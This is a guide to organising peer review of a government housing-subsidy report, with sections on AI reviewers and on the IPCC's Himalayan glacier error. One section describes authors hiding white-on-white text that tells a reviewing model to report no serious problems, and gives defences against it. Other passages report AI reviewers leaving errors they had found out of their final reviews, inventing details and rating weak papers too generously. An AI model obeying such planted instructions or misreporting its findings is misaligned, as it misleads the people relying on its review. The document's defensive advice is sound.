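When reviewers choose for themselves what to comment on, serious gaps can remain after review. *Impact of peer review on reports of randomised trials* (Hopewell, Collins and colleagues, 2014) compared the first and final versions of 93 trial reports from journals that publish their reviews. A typical manuscript had two reviewers. After review, 38 per cent of the reports still did not explain how the researchers had produced the random assignment, half did not make clear who knew which treatment patients were getting, and 55 per cent did not report the main results adequately.

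Reviewers asked for fairly few changes, and most of them were good. In 27 reports, authors toned down their conclusions to fit the results. But in 15, authors added unplanned analyses at a reviewer's request without saying so, and in three, the conclusions became stronger than the results justified. The sample includes only published papers, so it misses bad papers that reviewers stopped.

A reviewer of the housing draft might likewise ask for the pilot's results by age, family size and district. If the subsidy had no effect on evictions and the analysts tested 20 such groups, about one would show a "significant" effect by chance at the usual 5 per cent level. The organiser can allow such requests but require the authors to label the new analysis, record who asked for it and add it to the evidence file.

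Structured forms can also stop a reviewer's opinion of a policy from affecting her judgment of the evidence. *Discovery Stack Pilot demonstrates the feasibility and outcomes* (McGargill, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in which reviewers of 18 biology manuscripts used one form for the quality of the research and another for its importance. Reviewers agreed more closely about quality than about importance, and they rated some sound papers as unimportant. The participants were volunteers, and the pilot did not count errors. For the housing report, reviewers could use one form to judge whether the estimates are sound and another to judge whether the subsidy is a good idea.

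The organiser might divide the work like this:

| Person | Answers for | What she returns |
|---|---|---|
| **Research assistant** | Fabricated references, unsupported citations and wrong numbers | A result for every row she checked |
| **Economist from another ministry** | Calculations and code | Her own household count and cost estimate |
| **Two housing economists, working separately** | Invalid inferences | A verdict on each step from the evidence to the recommendation |
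| **Specialist in evaluations of subsidies** | Omitted evidence | A list of studies the draft should cover, written before she sees its references |
| **Statistician** | Overstated certainty | Each claim in the summary beside the range in the annex |

Everyone should report what they checked, even if they found nothing wrong. They should also receive the whole draft and feel free to comment outside their assignment, because some errors fall outside every reviewer's assignment. For example, the programmer may confirm the monthly payment and the economists may accept the estimate of the landlords' share, while nobody notices that the summary counts that share as a benefit to tenants.

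### Independence

A reviewer should have no personal reason to approve the draft. *Why training and specialization is needed for peer review* (Patel, 2014) describes a rule at the journal *F1000Research* that referees suggested by authors must not come from the authors' institution or have worked with them in the past five years. A ministry could adopt this rule and also exclude anyone who hopes for its next research contract. The official who wants the subsidy should not choose the reviewers or see their comments before the authors do. In a small country, the housing economists may all have worked with one another. The organiser may then have to look abroad or give the author's former colleague a task whose answer can be checked, such as rebuilding the cost estimate.

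Reviewers who are independent of the authors may not be independent of each other in the sense the formula requires. Three professors who have never met the analysts may all believe that rent subsidies work and overlook the same weak study. A reviewer with an opposing interest can therefore be useful. The landlords' association, for example, has good reason to look for errors that make the subsidy seem more effective than it is. Its economist should be able to raise objections but not help judge whether the authors have answered them.

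Reviewers who do not know each other can also make the same mistake if they use the AI system behind the draft. If that system misread an evaluation and three reviewers ask it to summarise the evaluation, they may all get the same misreading and take it as confirmation. The organiser should tell reviewers which system the analysts used, ask them to record their own AI use, and have them open the source itself when they disagree with the draft or rely on it. The same precautions apply when the organiser adds an AI system to the panel as a reviewer.

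Reviewers can also protect themselves from the draft's influence by writing down their own answer before they read it. The organiser sends each reviewer the question, a description of the pilot and the household data or official statistics, but not the analysts' results. Each spends an hour or two writing down a rough estimate with a range, the studies she would rely on and the facts that would change her mind. Suppose an economist expects the national subsidy to cost between €85 million and €105 million a year. If the draft says €72 million, a figure that would probably have looked reasonable to her without her own estimate, she has a reason to ask how the analysts counted households.

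This step is particularly good for finding omitted evidence, because the list of studies the reviewer wrote beforehand can include one that the draft leaves out. Its effect on policy reviews is largely untested, and the case for it rests mainly on the experiments on automation bias. A reviewer who has committed herself to a number may also defend it too long, so the organiser should ask her to explain the difference between her number and the draft's rather than decide which is right.

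### Paying reviewers

Paying reviewers brings in reviews faster, but there is little evidence that it makes reviewers more careful. In *Effect of Monetary Incentives on Peer Review Acceptance and Completion*, Cotton, Alam and colleagues (2025) alternated ordinary invitations with offers of $250 at a medical journal. About 50 per cent of the paid invitations led to a completed review, compared with 42 per cent of the unpaid ones. The paid reviews arrived about a day sooner and were no better or worse than the unpaid reviews.

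The journal *Biology Open* saw a larger effect when it attached conditions to payment. It paid £220 per manuscript to reviewers who had signed up in advance, but only if they finished on time and an editor judged the review good enough. Research Information's *Biology Open paid peer review model cuts times to five working days* reports that these reviewers accepted 67 per cent of invitations, against 23 per cent for ordinary ones, and that editors gave low scores to fewer of their reports. The average time to a decision fell from 37.7 working days to 5.5. The comparison was not randomised, and people who sign up for fast paid work may be quicker anyway.

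A University of Bern project called ERROR pays reviewers to find errors in published papers. According to Dementia Researcher's *Cash for catching scientific errors*, reviewers get up to 1,000 Swiss francs for checking a paper and a bonus of up to 2,500 that rises with the severity of the errors they find. The paper's authors must agree to the review and share their data and code. Russell Poldrack, who did the project's first review, told The Transmitter that it was "totally different" from ordinary review because the job was to check whether the work was correct instead of picking apart its design. Progress has been slow, though, and many of the people the project approaches decline or stop answering.

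Bonuses for errors could also encourage reviewers to exaggerate minor faults, and someone would have to settle disputes about severity. For a policy report, a flat fee for completing an assigned check seems better, because a reviewer who honestly finds nothing earns as much as one who finds ten mistakes. *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review* (2026) warns that journals that start paying may lose volunteers who think their time is worth more than the fee. A ministry has less reason to worry about this, since paying five reviewers €1,000 each would cost less than 0.01 per cent of one year of the subsidy.

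### Planting errors as a routine

An organiser who uses the same panel several times a year can test how well it catches errors by planting some in a few of the drafts. She makes a separate review copy, changes perhaps ten details to introduce errors of all seven types, and records each change. The share of each type that the panel catches shows which kind of reviewer it lacks.

The same count can be used to estimate the number of real errors. If the panel finds 6 of the 10 planted errors and 9 real ones, it has presumably found about 60 per cent of the real ones too, so there were about 15 and about 6 remain. But ten planted errors is a small sample, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for 6 out of 10 runs from 26 to 88 per cent, which puts the number of real errors between about 10 and 35. Pooling the results of several drafts narrows the range. The estimate also depends on the planted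 errors being as hard to find as the real ones, but people who invent mistakes may well make them too obvious.

Planting errors involves deceiving reviewers, so the organiser needs their consent. The reviewers in the *BMJ* training trial had agreed to take part. *The present and future of peer review* (2025) notes that consent is hard to obtain in trials of reviewing, and that people may behave differently when they know about the experiment. A reasonable compromise is to tell reviewers when they join that some drafts during the year will contain planted errors, without telling them which. It helps if this makes them more suspicious of every draft. The organiser should reveal the planted errors soon after the comments arrive and use the results to improve the panel, not to embarrass anyone. Each draft's authors should also know about the planted errors, since they will otherwise receive comments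 on mistakes they didn't make.

The worst outcome would be publishing a planted error, so the organiser should never plant errors in the authors' master copy or in a version that goes to the public or a minister. The authors make their revisions in the clean master. Before publication, someone other than the organiser checks the final text against the list of planted errors, in case an author has copied one from a review copy.

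Testing reviewers on an old report with known errors avoids this danger. Proctor and colleagues propose a similar approach for training scientists, using test manuscripts that would show which errors people commonly miss. Patel would require reviewers of clinical trials to pass periodic tests to be accredited. But reviewers will know they are taking a test and may try harder than usual.

### Estimating the errors that remain

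If two reviewers read the same draft separately, you can estimate how many errors they both missed without planting any. Suppose one finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's 12. If her 10 are also half of all the errors in the draft, the total is 20. Between them the reviewers found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16, so about 4 remain.

Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, traces this method to the mathematician George Pólya, who described it for proofreaders in 1975. If the reviewers find a and b errors, with c in common,

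estimated total = ab/c, and estimated number unfound = (a − c)(b − c)/c.

The organiser should collect the two lists before the reviewers talk to each other, and remove false alarms. She also has to decide whether two differently worded comments describe the same error, and a few of these decisions can change the estimate of unfound errors a lot. The estimate is 4 if the lists have 6 errors in common, 7 if they have 5, and 12 if they have 4.

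Shared blind spots make the estimate too low. If the draft also contained 10 code errors that neither reviewer could see, their lists would still be 12 and 10 with 6 in common, but 14 errors would remain instead of 4. Differences in difficulty also lower the estimate. In the draft with nine easy and eleven hard errors, two reviewers would each find about 6, with about 3 in common, so the formula would give a total of 12 instead of 20. Tierney (1983), in *The hazards of optimal proofreading*, warned that assuming an equal chance of finding every misprint can be "extremely misleading".

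Software engineers adopted the method in 1992 to decide whether to inspect a document again, and ran into the same problem. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) found that no version was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and that the method substantially underestimated the remaining defects. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam) reported better results after adding a correction based on experience from earlier inspections. A ministry could do the same once it had records from several reports.

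Assigned review makes the method fail in the opposite direction. If a research assistant finds 7 bad citations and an economist finds 5 bad inferences, their lists share no errors, and the formula requires dividing by zero. The organiser can still use the formula within one class of error, for instance by comparing the two housing economists' lists.

With only two reviewers, the organiser should treat the result as a rough minimum. Because a single error could be worth €21.6 million a year, an estimate of 4 unfound errors is a good reason to pay for a third reviewer. She should choose someone whose training differs from that of the first two.

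## Using AI systems as reviewers

An organiser who wants another reviewer could also use an AI system. In late 2025 the AAAI conference, a large meeting on artificial intelligence, added one AI review to at least two human reviews of each paper. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that the system reviewed 22,977 papers in less than a day, for under a dollar each. Dealing with such a system's comments takes more resources, in people's time, than running it.

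### Setting up an AI review

Usually, one model reads the draft and lists everything that looks wrong. A second model, or the same one with different instructions, rechecks each item and deletes the false alarms. A person then decides which of the remaining items are errors.

Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, built a checker like this from OpenAI's GPT-5. The first model looks only for objective mistakes, such as miscalculations. The second removes false alarms and marks any mistake that could change a result. In the housing report, the first might flag that the summary and the annex give different costs. The second would drop the flag if the figures covered different years, and an economist would settle whatever remained.

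Splitting the search into separate passes helps. The AAAI system checked the evaluation methods, the mathematics and other aspects in separate passes, and it could run code and search the web. In a test with 783 planted errors, it found 64 per cent, while a single request for a review found 43 per cent. A ministry could make one pass for each of the seven types of error in the housing report.

An AI system can find an error and then leave it out of the finished review. When the AAAI system checked the significance of the research, it caught 53 per cent of the planted errors of that kind, but its final review mentioned only 45 per cent. The organiser should therefore ask for the full list of items, each with its location and the exact words at fault, instead of a polished review.

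A polished review is also harder to judge. As Duan and Li (2026) point out in *TADDLE*, a person who hasn't read a paper usually writes something short or generic, while a model that has misread it produces a long, confident review with invented details. An AI system's false alarms can therefore seem plausible. Duan and Li built a system to audit AI reviews, and it caught about three-quarters of the deficient ones in a test set of 90. It is useful as a filter, but a person still has to read the draft.

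### Tests with planted errors

*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) reports the lowest detection rates. Alharbi tested two models that anyone can download, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, on papers too recent for either model to have seen in training. Alharbi put 145 errors into 55 of the papers, such as a number in the abstract that contradicted a table, and made sure a reader could detect each one.

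With an ordinary request for a review, the models found 12.1 per cent of the errors. Adding an instruction to check numbers and figures against the rest of the paper raised this to 22.2 per cent. Under the ordinary request, neither model found any reversed trends, such as a claim that accuracy fell when the tables showed it rising. Half the reviews based on text alone described figures that the models had never received. The models gave clearly rejected papers at least 7 out of 10, while human reviewers had given them 3.4.

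Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026), in *ProReviewer*, trained a small model to review papers. It keeps a log of claims to verify and questions to resolve, which it uses to choose which section to read next. They compared it with six other systems on 115 papers, each with one planted error in a finding, result or conclusion. ProReviewer found 27 per cent of the errors, and the runner-up, which used a model about 50 times as large, found 21 per cent. That gap is only about seven papers, so it could be chance. ProReviewer recorded some of the missed errors in its log but left them out of its review.

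In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) planted 1,164 contradictions in 257 papers and graded each by its distance from the paper's main claims. Their system, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4, went through each paper three times and wrote four reviews. At least one of the four caught more than 70 per cent of the contradictions in main claims, about four times as many as the best older system. Part of the gain came from the model, because one of the older systems also improved considerably when it ran on Claude.

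Teo and colleagues then tested their system on real errors, using papers that their authors had withdrawn. It identified the stated reason for withdrawal in only 16 per cent of cases, or 26 per cent if a similar criticism counted. Most of these papers were in theoretical mathematics and physics, while the system was designed for machine learning, and some withdrawal notices were vague. Planted errors may also be easier to find. In a sample of 50 planted contradictions, human raters judged that about a third did not fit smoothly with the surrounding sentences.

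Later tests used stronger models. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (November 2026) used 100 planted errors to test models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which its author ran in June. The table shows its results alongside those of the other tests.

| Test | System | Planted errors | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alharbi | Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large | 145 | 12%, or 22% with an instruction to verify |
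| Fang and colleagues | ProReviewer, a small specialised model | 115 | 27% |
| Bianchi and colleagues | GPT-5 with a false-alarm filter | 90 | 60% |
| Biswas and colleagues | An unnamed leading model, in stages | 783 | 64% |
| Teo and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4, four reviews per paper | 1,164 | Over 70% of those in main claims, fewer elsewhere |
| *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* | GPT-5.5, the best single system | 100 | 71% |
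| *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* | All the general-purpose models together | 100 | 91% |

The worst tool in the last test, which found 30 errors, was a dedicated reviewing product, so specialised tools don't always perform better. General-purpose models cost about four cents per error found. Companies have released stronger models since June, and these may well do better. The best models already seem to be getting better at reading figures. *SciTrue* (2026), which tested models on checking claims against tables and figures, reports that Claude Fable 5 scored only 1.8 points lower on figures than on tables, compared with 14.4 points lower for a smaller open model.

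We can't conclude from GPT-5.5's 71 per cent and the *BMJ* reviewers' 29 per cent that the software is better, because the errors were different and none of these tests gave people the same doctored papers.

### Errors in published papers

Bianchi and colleagues also ran their GPT-5 checker on 2,500 published AI papers. It flagged at least one mistake in 99 per cent of the papers, and an average of 4.7 per paper. The average rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025 at the NeurIPS conference, from 4.1 in 2018 to 5.2 in 2025 at the ICLR conference, and from 5.0 in 2022–23 to 5.5 in 2025 at the journal TMLR.

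These are counts of flags, not confirmed mistakes. The researchers checked 316 flags by hand and confirmed 263, or 83.2 per cent. The checker also missed 40 per cent of planted errors, so a rough estimate of the true average is 4.7 × 0.832 / 0.6, or about 6.5 mistakes per paper. Both rates are uncertain, because the 316 flags came from papers in which the checker had reported at least one potentially serious mistake, and real mistakes may be harder to find than planted ones.

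Most of the mistakes were minor. The researchers judged 86 of the 263 to be potentially serious, and the checker had marked 62 of those. The rise over time may partly reflect longer papers, but it also appeared when the checker read only the first ten pages of NeurIPS papers.

One of the errors the checker caught was plausible. A paper described a dataset as having 30 million pairs when it actually has about 0.3 million. The checker had no search tool, so it must have relied on what it had learned about the dataset in training. A model is unlikely to have learned how many households took part in a housing pilot in two cities, so the ministry would have to supply the records.

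### Comparisons with human experts

The most detailed comparison is *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* by Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that tested citation checkers. In the study, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' referees and from three AI models with access to the papers' code and supplementary files.

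| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best-rated human on each paper | 92% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 50% |
| Lowest-rated human on each paper | 79% | 36% |

The models made more false criticisms than the best referee, but their correct ones were more often important. GPT-5.2's lead in the last column is statistically significant, but the other two models' leads could be due to chance. The models could submit only five criticisms per paper, which may have improved their results by making them leave out weaker points. About a quarter of their criticisms were ones no referee had made, and 82 per cent of those were correct.

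The models did better at checking statistical assumptions, reading the code and noticing mismatches between sections, all of which the scientists praised in their comments. One scientist was impressed that GPT-5.2 had compared a paper's equations with its code, and admitted not doing this regularly because it takes so long.

The most common complaint was that the models lacked knowledge of a field's norms. GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper for leaving out details that researchers at CERN, the European physics laboratory, routinely keep internal. The models also often reported something as missing when it was there. Claude Opus 4.5 criticized an air-quality paper for failing to correct a known bias, although the paper included a procedure for doing so.

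The AAAI survey, which received 5,834 responses from authors and reviewers, found a similar pattern. Respondents rated the AI reviews higher for finding technical errors, but thought they overemphasized minor issues and were weak at judging whether the research mattered. Among reviewers and conference officials, 47 per cent agreed that the AI review raised concerns a person would have struggled to catch, and 49 per cent agreed that it missed points a person would probably have caught. Responding was voluntary, so people with strong opinions may be overrepresented.

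In the housing report, an AI reviewer with the script and the raw data would be well suited to looking for the missing households, and it should also find the contradiction between the summary and the annex. It would be less reliable at judging whether a caveat matters in the local housing market. Newer models are not always better reviewers. On a benchmark that Kim and colleagues built from their study, Claude Opus 4.7 raised 39 per cent of the referees' best criticisms and Opus 4.5 raised 38 per cent, while GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than GPT-5.2.

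These tests reveal little about fabricated references and unsupported citations, because ProReviewer read only the manuscript and Alharbi removed the reference lists. Evidence from law suggests that models still struggle to catch subtler citation errors. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) reports that models caught nearly all the easy errors in legal citations but only 36 to 61 per cent of the hard ones in court opinions. They were much less likely to detect an error when a citation named the right case but the wrong passage, as one of Deloitte's did.

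An AI reviewer can also make the mistake it is supposed to catch. Two people checked the log entries behind ProReviewer's criticisms and found that 13 per cent did not match the paper under review. Some contained numbers from the wrong row or column of a table, like the housing draft's 18 per cent.

AI feedback can also go to the reviewers instead of the authors. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, ran a randomised trial at ICLR in which a system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5 commented on nearly 19,000 human reviews. It pointed out vague criticisms, rude remarks and questions that the paper already answered. About 27 per cent of the reviewers who got feedback revised their reviews, compared with 9 per cent of the control group. Researchers who didn't know which version was which found the revised reviews clearer and more informative. The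 system was designed not to suggest new criticisms, so the trial can't show whether AI feedback helps reviewers find more errors.

### What false alarms cost

Suppose a policy report contains 500 claims, of which 10 are wrong. A tool finds 80 per cent of the wrong ones and flags 5 per cent of the correct ones. It will report 8 real errors and about 25 false ones (5 per cent of 490), so only a quarter of its 33 flags are real. In general, if a share p of the claims is wrong, the tool finds a share d of those and wrongly flags a share f of the rest,

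share of flags that are real = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

At ten minutes per flag, a research assistant needs five and a half hours to check all 33 flags, and spends a little over four of those hours on correct claims. This is still a good use of time, because checking all 500 claims would take 83 hours, and 33 claims chosen at random would contain less than one error on average. But if the flags concern reasoning and an economist needs half an hour for each, checking them takes more than 16 hours, including 12 spent on correct claims.

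A second model can reduce the checking time by filtering out false alarms. Suppose it removes four-fifths of them but also deletes one of the 8 real errors. That leaves 7 real and 5 false flags, which the assistant can check in two hours. Whether saving three and a half hours is worth losing an error depends on which error it is. If it is the household count, the filter has removed a mistake of €21.6 million a year. The organiser should keep the deleted items and have someone check any that affect the recommendation.

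The share of flags that are correct depends as much on the quality of the draft as on the tool. If 50 of the 500 claims were wrong, the same tool would flag 40 real errors and about 23 correct claims, so nearly two-thirds of its flags would be right. This helps explain why Bianchi's checker was right 83 per cent of the time on papers that nearly all contained mistakes. A ministry with careful analysts should expect a lower figure.

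### Shared mistakes

An AI reviewer may repeat the drafting model's misreadings, and so may human reviewers who consult the same system. The evidence for this is indirect. When Kim and colleagues paired criticisms by different reviewers of the same paper, 21 per cent of pairs from two AI models made the same point, compared with 3 per cent of pairs from two people. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so using a different company's model for the review may not prevent this.

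There are signs that AI reviewers also overlook the same errors, which is different from agreeing on what to criticise. If five models each found 60 of 100 planted errors and their misses were unrelated, together they would miss about one. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, the general-purpose models together missed nine, though some of those may have been hard to find. *SciTrue* reports that adding a new model to a group helped less as the models became stronger and more alike.

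Alharbi's study comes close to directly testing whether a model is especially likely to miss its own errors, because Pixtral-Large proposed the planted errors and later reviewed the papers. Pixtral-Large missed at least three-quarters of them overall, but Qwen, which had no part in writing them, missed even more, so the study showed no sign of this weakness. However, these errors were deliberate, and the results may differ for errors a model makes unintentionally, such as by misreading a source.

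At a minimum, the reviewing model should come from a different company than the drafting model and work from the original evaluation, not the draft's summary of it. It can extract the finding before it receives the draft, and a person can then compare that finding with the draft's version.

### Text written to sway the reviewer

An author can hide text in a draft, for instance in white letters on a white page, that instructs the reviewing model to report no serious problems. Teo and colleagues tested explicit manipulation of this general kind and found that automated reviewers remain vulnerable to it. More subtly, authors could learn which phrasing gets favorable reviews from the software. Some respondents to the AAAI survey worried that researchers would start writing papers for the AI reviewer instead of for good science.

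Alharbi gave the same papers prestigious, obscure or no affiliations and found no effect on the scores or the errors detected. But the same models gave weak papers high marks even without hidden text, so an author might not need to manipulate the review to get a good score.

A ministry's own analysts have less to gain from hiding instructions to the reviewing model in a draft than authors who want a paper accepted. Contractors and lobby groups may have more to gain, and an outside document that the model opens could also contain hidden instructions. The organiser can remove invisible text by converting each page to an image and extracting the words from that. She can also plant a few errors in a separate copy and check whether the tool still reports them. Neither precaution stops flattery in the visible text from influencing the tool, which is one reason the tool should never decide whether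 a draft passes.

### Checking less after a clean result

In the example with 500 claims, the tool leaves 467 unflagged, and 2 of them are wrong. The error rate among those claims has fallen from 2 per cent to 0.4 per cent. It is reasonable to check them less but not to stop checking them, because the errors the tool missed may also be the hardest for people to see.

Experiments on automation bias give good reason to expect that some reviewers will read less closely when they have an AI review, but there is little direct evidence of this. In the AAAI survey, only 14 per cent of reviewers and officials reported that the AI review had changed their view of the paper. That is mildly reassuring about undue influence, but people may not notice that they have read less closely. Several respondents feared a long-term decline in reviewing skill.

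*Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) sets out a randomised pilot that would address part of the question. Fifty students will each submit a review, which they cannot change afterwards. The pilot will then compare the effect of AI feedback with that of the same amount of extra time without it. The researchers will count the major problems each group finds, the false ones it reports and the judgments it changes for the worse.

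An organiser can copy the first step now by withholding the AI system's flags until the human reviewers submit their comments. She should also label the remaining claims "not flagged" instead of "checked", since nobody has opened their sources.

### The IPCC's list of limits

The IPCC's *Workshop on Engaging Diverse Knowledge Systems, Workshop on Methods of Assessment* (2026), the unendorsed workshop briefing that described UNEP's ban on AI drafting, also includes a table headed "What AI cannot do". The briefing argues that these limits come from the systems' architecture and that incremental improvements will not remove them.

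| What AI cannot do, according to the briefing | What the tests suggest |
|---|---|
| Replace expert judgment on scientific quality | GPT-5.2's criticisms beat the best referee's on a combined score, but models often misjudge what a field accepts |
| Assess causation or resolve scientific disagreement | GPT-5 answered structured questions about a possible cause of cancer much as experts did, but ProReviewer missed errors about the direction of cause and effect |
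| Understand context beyond its training data | Systems can search for newer work and review papers they have never seen, but they lack unwritten knowledge of a field |
| Assign confidence or likelihood ratings | None of these studies tested this, though Alharbi's models were far too generous to weak papers |
| Settle questions of value | No test of accuracy can show who should decide |
| Ensure its own transparency | ProReviewer links each criticism to a log, and 84 per cent of those checked held up against both the log and the paper |
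| Work without human direction | ProReviewer chooses what to read next, but people set its task |

The first three limits look too absolute. If experts rate a model's criticisms as highly as a good referee's, it is hard to argue that the model can't assess research at all. Detection rates have also varied greatly between models, which counts against the view that the architecture fixes what models can do.

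The briefing's case for keeping experts in charge is still good. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* covers 24 papers about one virus, and the other tests also mostly concern single papers. An IPCC author has to weigh hundreds of studies that use different methods and disagree, and then state how confident readers should be. None of these studies tested AI systems on that task, which a ministry deciding on rent subsidies also faces on a smaller scale.

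Some items on the list concern who should be responsible for a decision more than what a model can do. People who answer to voters should decide whether help for tenants is worth higher taxes, even if a model can argue either side well. Requiring officials to make that choice will still make sense when models improve, but rules based on a model's inability to judge evidence may need rewriting after the next test.

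## Deciding on comments and correcting published errors

After reviewers send in their comments, someone has to decide which are right and make sure the text changes. Otherwise the organisation may publish an error that a reviewer has already found. This happened with the IPCC's 2007 report on the impacts of climate change, and the IPCC kept good enough records for outsiders to work out how later.

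### The Himalayan glaciers

A careful reader could have caught the contradictions in the report's chapter on Asia without consulting another source. The chapter gave a very high likelihood of Himalayan glaciers "disappearing by the year 2035 and perhaps sooner" if the Earth kept warming at the current rate. But according to the next sentence, their area would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year, which means they would not have disappeared. The same section also gave their present area as three million hectares, or 30,000 square kilometres, which is less than a third of the area they were supposed to shrink to.

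The real rate of loss was far lower. *Assessing an IPCC assessment* (2010), an investigation by the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency (PBL), put the rate at probably 0.1 to 0.5 per cent of the glaciers' area a year. At that rate, the glaciers would lose between 3 and 13 per cent of their area from 2007 to 2035.

The figures came from the glaciologist V. M. Kotlyakov, who wrote in 1996 that the total area of glaciers outside the polar regions would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by 2350. In 1999 an Indian magazine, *Down to Earth*, applied the figures to the Himalaya and printed the year as 2035. The IPCC's authors cited a 2005 report by the conservation group WWF instead of either source. PBL traces the first mention of 2035 through that report to a *New Scientist* story about an unpublished study that gave no such date.

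Bidisha Banerjee and George Collins, writing for Yale Climate Connections, think the IPCC authors copied the magazine rather than the WWF report they cited. The wording is nearly identical to the magazine's, and the WWF report doesn't contain the figure of 500,000. Their best evidence is an arithmetic error. One glacier had retreated 2,840 metres in 121 years, or 23 metres a year, but the magazine divided by 21 and got 135. The IPCC chapter also has 135, while the WWF report has 23. Two people are unlikely to have made that error independently, so the WWF citation was probably added late.

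According to the InterAcademy Council, whose 2010 review of the IPCC examined the case, six experts reviewed this section in the first draft and none of them criticised it. The second draft drew more useful comments:

| Who commented | What they pointed out | What the authors replied | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Saltz, an Israeli researcher | Glaciers that have disappeared cannot cover 100,000 square kilometres | "Missed to clarify this one" | Nothing |
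| Hayley Fowler of Newcastle University | Some western glaciers seemed to be growing, according to papers she listed | They could not get hold of the papers and would consider them for the final version | Nothing |
| Another reviewer | A table of Himalayan glaciers cannot show that they are melting faster than glaciers elsewhere | "Revised the section" | Nothing |
| A member of the IPCC's support staff | The whole section had only one reference | "More references added" | Two new references, one of them to the WWF report |
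| The Japanese government | The stated probability of melting was questionable | They had made appropriate revisions | The word "likely" appeared in one sentence |
| The Indian government, on the draft summary | The conclusion was "very drastic" and needed a reference or should go | They had removed and shortened the text | The claim left the Summary for Policymakers but stayed in the chapter |

The request for references did harm because the authors responded by attaching a citation to a false claim, which made the claim look better supported. An analyst who asks an AI system to "add a source here" can easily do the same.

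Only the Indian government's objection worked, and that government hadn't commented on the stronger version of the claim in the chapter. The Hindu concluded that the Indian reviewers had read only the 20-page summary. But the authors knew that both versions relied on the same material. When a comment leads authors to delete a claim in one place, they should search for it everywhere else.

The InterAcademy Council blamed the authors for not considering Saltz's and Fowler's comments carefully, and the chapter's review editors for allowing this. The workload partly excuses them. The second draft of the Asia chapter drew 526 comments from experts and 145 from governments, so Saltz's seven-word comment was one of 671. But Banerjee and Collins found eight replies about this section that claimed a revision, and in five of those cases the text had not changed, which anyone comparing the two versions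 would have noticed within minutes.

Georg Kaser, a glaciologist who worked on the IPCC's physical science volume, says he warned the organisation about the paragraph in 2006, before publication. The paragraph stayed in print for nearly three years, until press reports in January 2010 forced the IPCC to withdraw it. Even then, according to Yale Climate Connections, readers could still download the section with no sign that it contained an error.

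### What the IPCC changed

The IPCC (2011) answered the Council's recommendations one by one. These were the main ones on review:

| The Council's recommendation | The IPCC's decision |
|---|---|
| Review editors should use their full authority to make sure authors consider the comments | Agreed, through guidance notes |
| Review editors should list the most significant issues. Authors should answer those in detail, other substantive comments briefly and editorial comments not at all | Agreed in principle, and left to further guidance |
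| Authors should document that they considered a range of scientific views | Agreed, with a rule that authors and review editors must consider the range of views |
| Governments should comment on the summary in writing before they meet to approve it | Already the practice, and now in the rules |
| The IPCC should tighten its rules on unpublished and unreviewed sources and label them in the report | Agreed, with stricter rules on what authors may cite, but a single reference list |

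The IPCC's rules on publishing comments and having reviewers cover the whole draft also date from 2011. Parts of its 2007 impacts report received too little expert review, despite more than 37,000 comments on the chapters.

The second recommendation seems to have had the least effect, since authors still have to answer every comment. The Council took the idea from the US National Research Council, where authors replied in writing only to the most significant issues and to any other substantive comments they rejected.

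The Council also saw a deeper problem in letting the scientists who lead a volume choose its review editors, because the people responsible for the report then pick its referees. It made no formal recommendation on this, but suggested giving the choice to a small group outside the writing process or to an international scientific body. Under the current IPCC rules, the leadership of each volume still chooses the review editors, and one of each chapter's review editors is normally a member of that leadership.

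In June 2012 the IPCC (2012) announced that it had finished carrying out the recommendations. The IPCC (2026) has since recorded a suggestion, made at an executive committee meeting, that another external evaluation could be useful.

### Tracing a summary back to its sources

The Dutch investigation began because parliament wanted to know whether it could still trust the IPCC. PBL could not redo an assessment that had taken hundreds of people five years, so it picked the 32 statements on regional impacts that policymakers were most likely to read. Its analysts traced each statement from the top summary through the lower summaries and the chapter to the cited literature, and in a few cases to that literature's own sources. They sent their findings to the IPCC's authors for comment, and the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences supervised the work.

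PBL found no significant errors in the 32 statements. One had a minor error, seven drew critical comments, and the other 24 passed. The error was in the number of Africans who would face greater water stress by 2020, which should have been 90 to 220 million instead of 75 to 250 million. The incorrect range came from adding up the ranges for different parts of the continent.

This mistake is easy to make in policy work. Suppose a housing ministry has two forecasts of newly eligible households, one with 10,000 in the north and 30,000 in the south, and the other with 20,000 and 15,000. The national totals are 40,000 and 35,000. If an analyst adds up the lowest figure for each region and then the highest, she gets a range of 25,000 to 50,000, and neither end matches either forecast's total.

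Most of the critical comments were about judgments that an outsider could not follow. For example, published estimates of the cost of adapting to sea-level rise ranged from 0 to 156 per cent of national income in different African countries, but the summary gave 5 to 10 per cent for the continent. When PBL asked the authors about such cases, they could often reconstruct the reasoning they hadn't written down.

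The most worrying case was a warning that some African countries could lose up to half their yields from rain-fed farming by 2020. The authors added it after the second draft, so no reviewer could question it, and it still appeared in the highest-level summary. The warning relied on a projection for dry years in Morocco, which PBL traced to a source that PBL could not find. An organiser can prevent this by requiring any factual claim added after the last round of review to go back to a reviewer.

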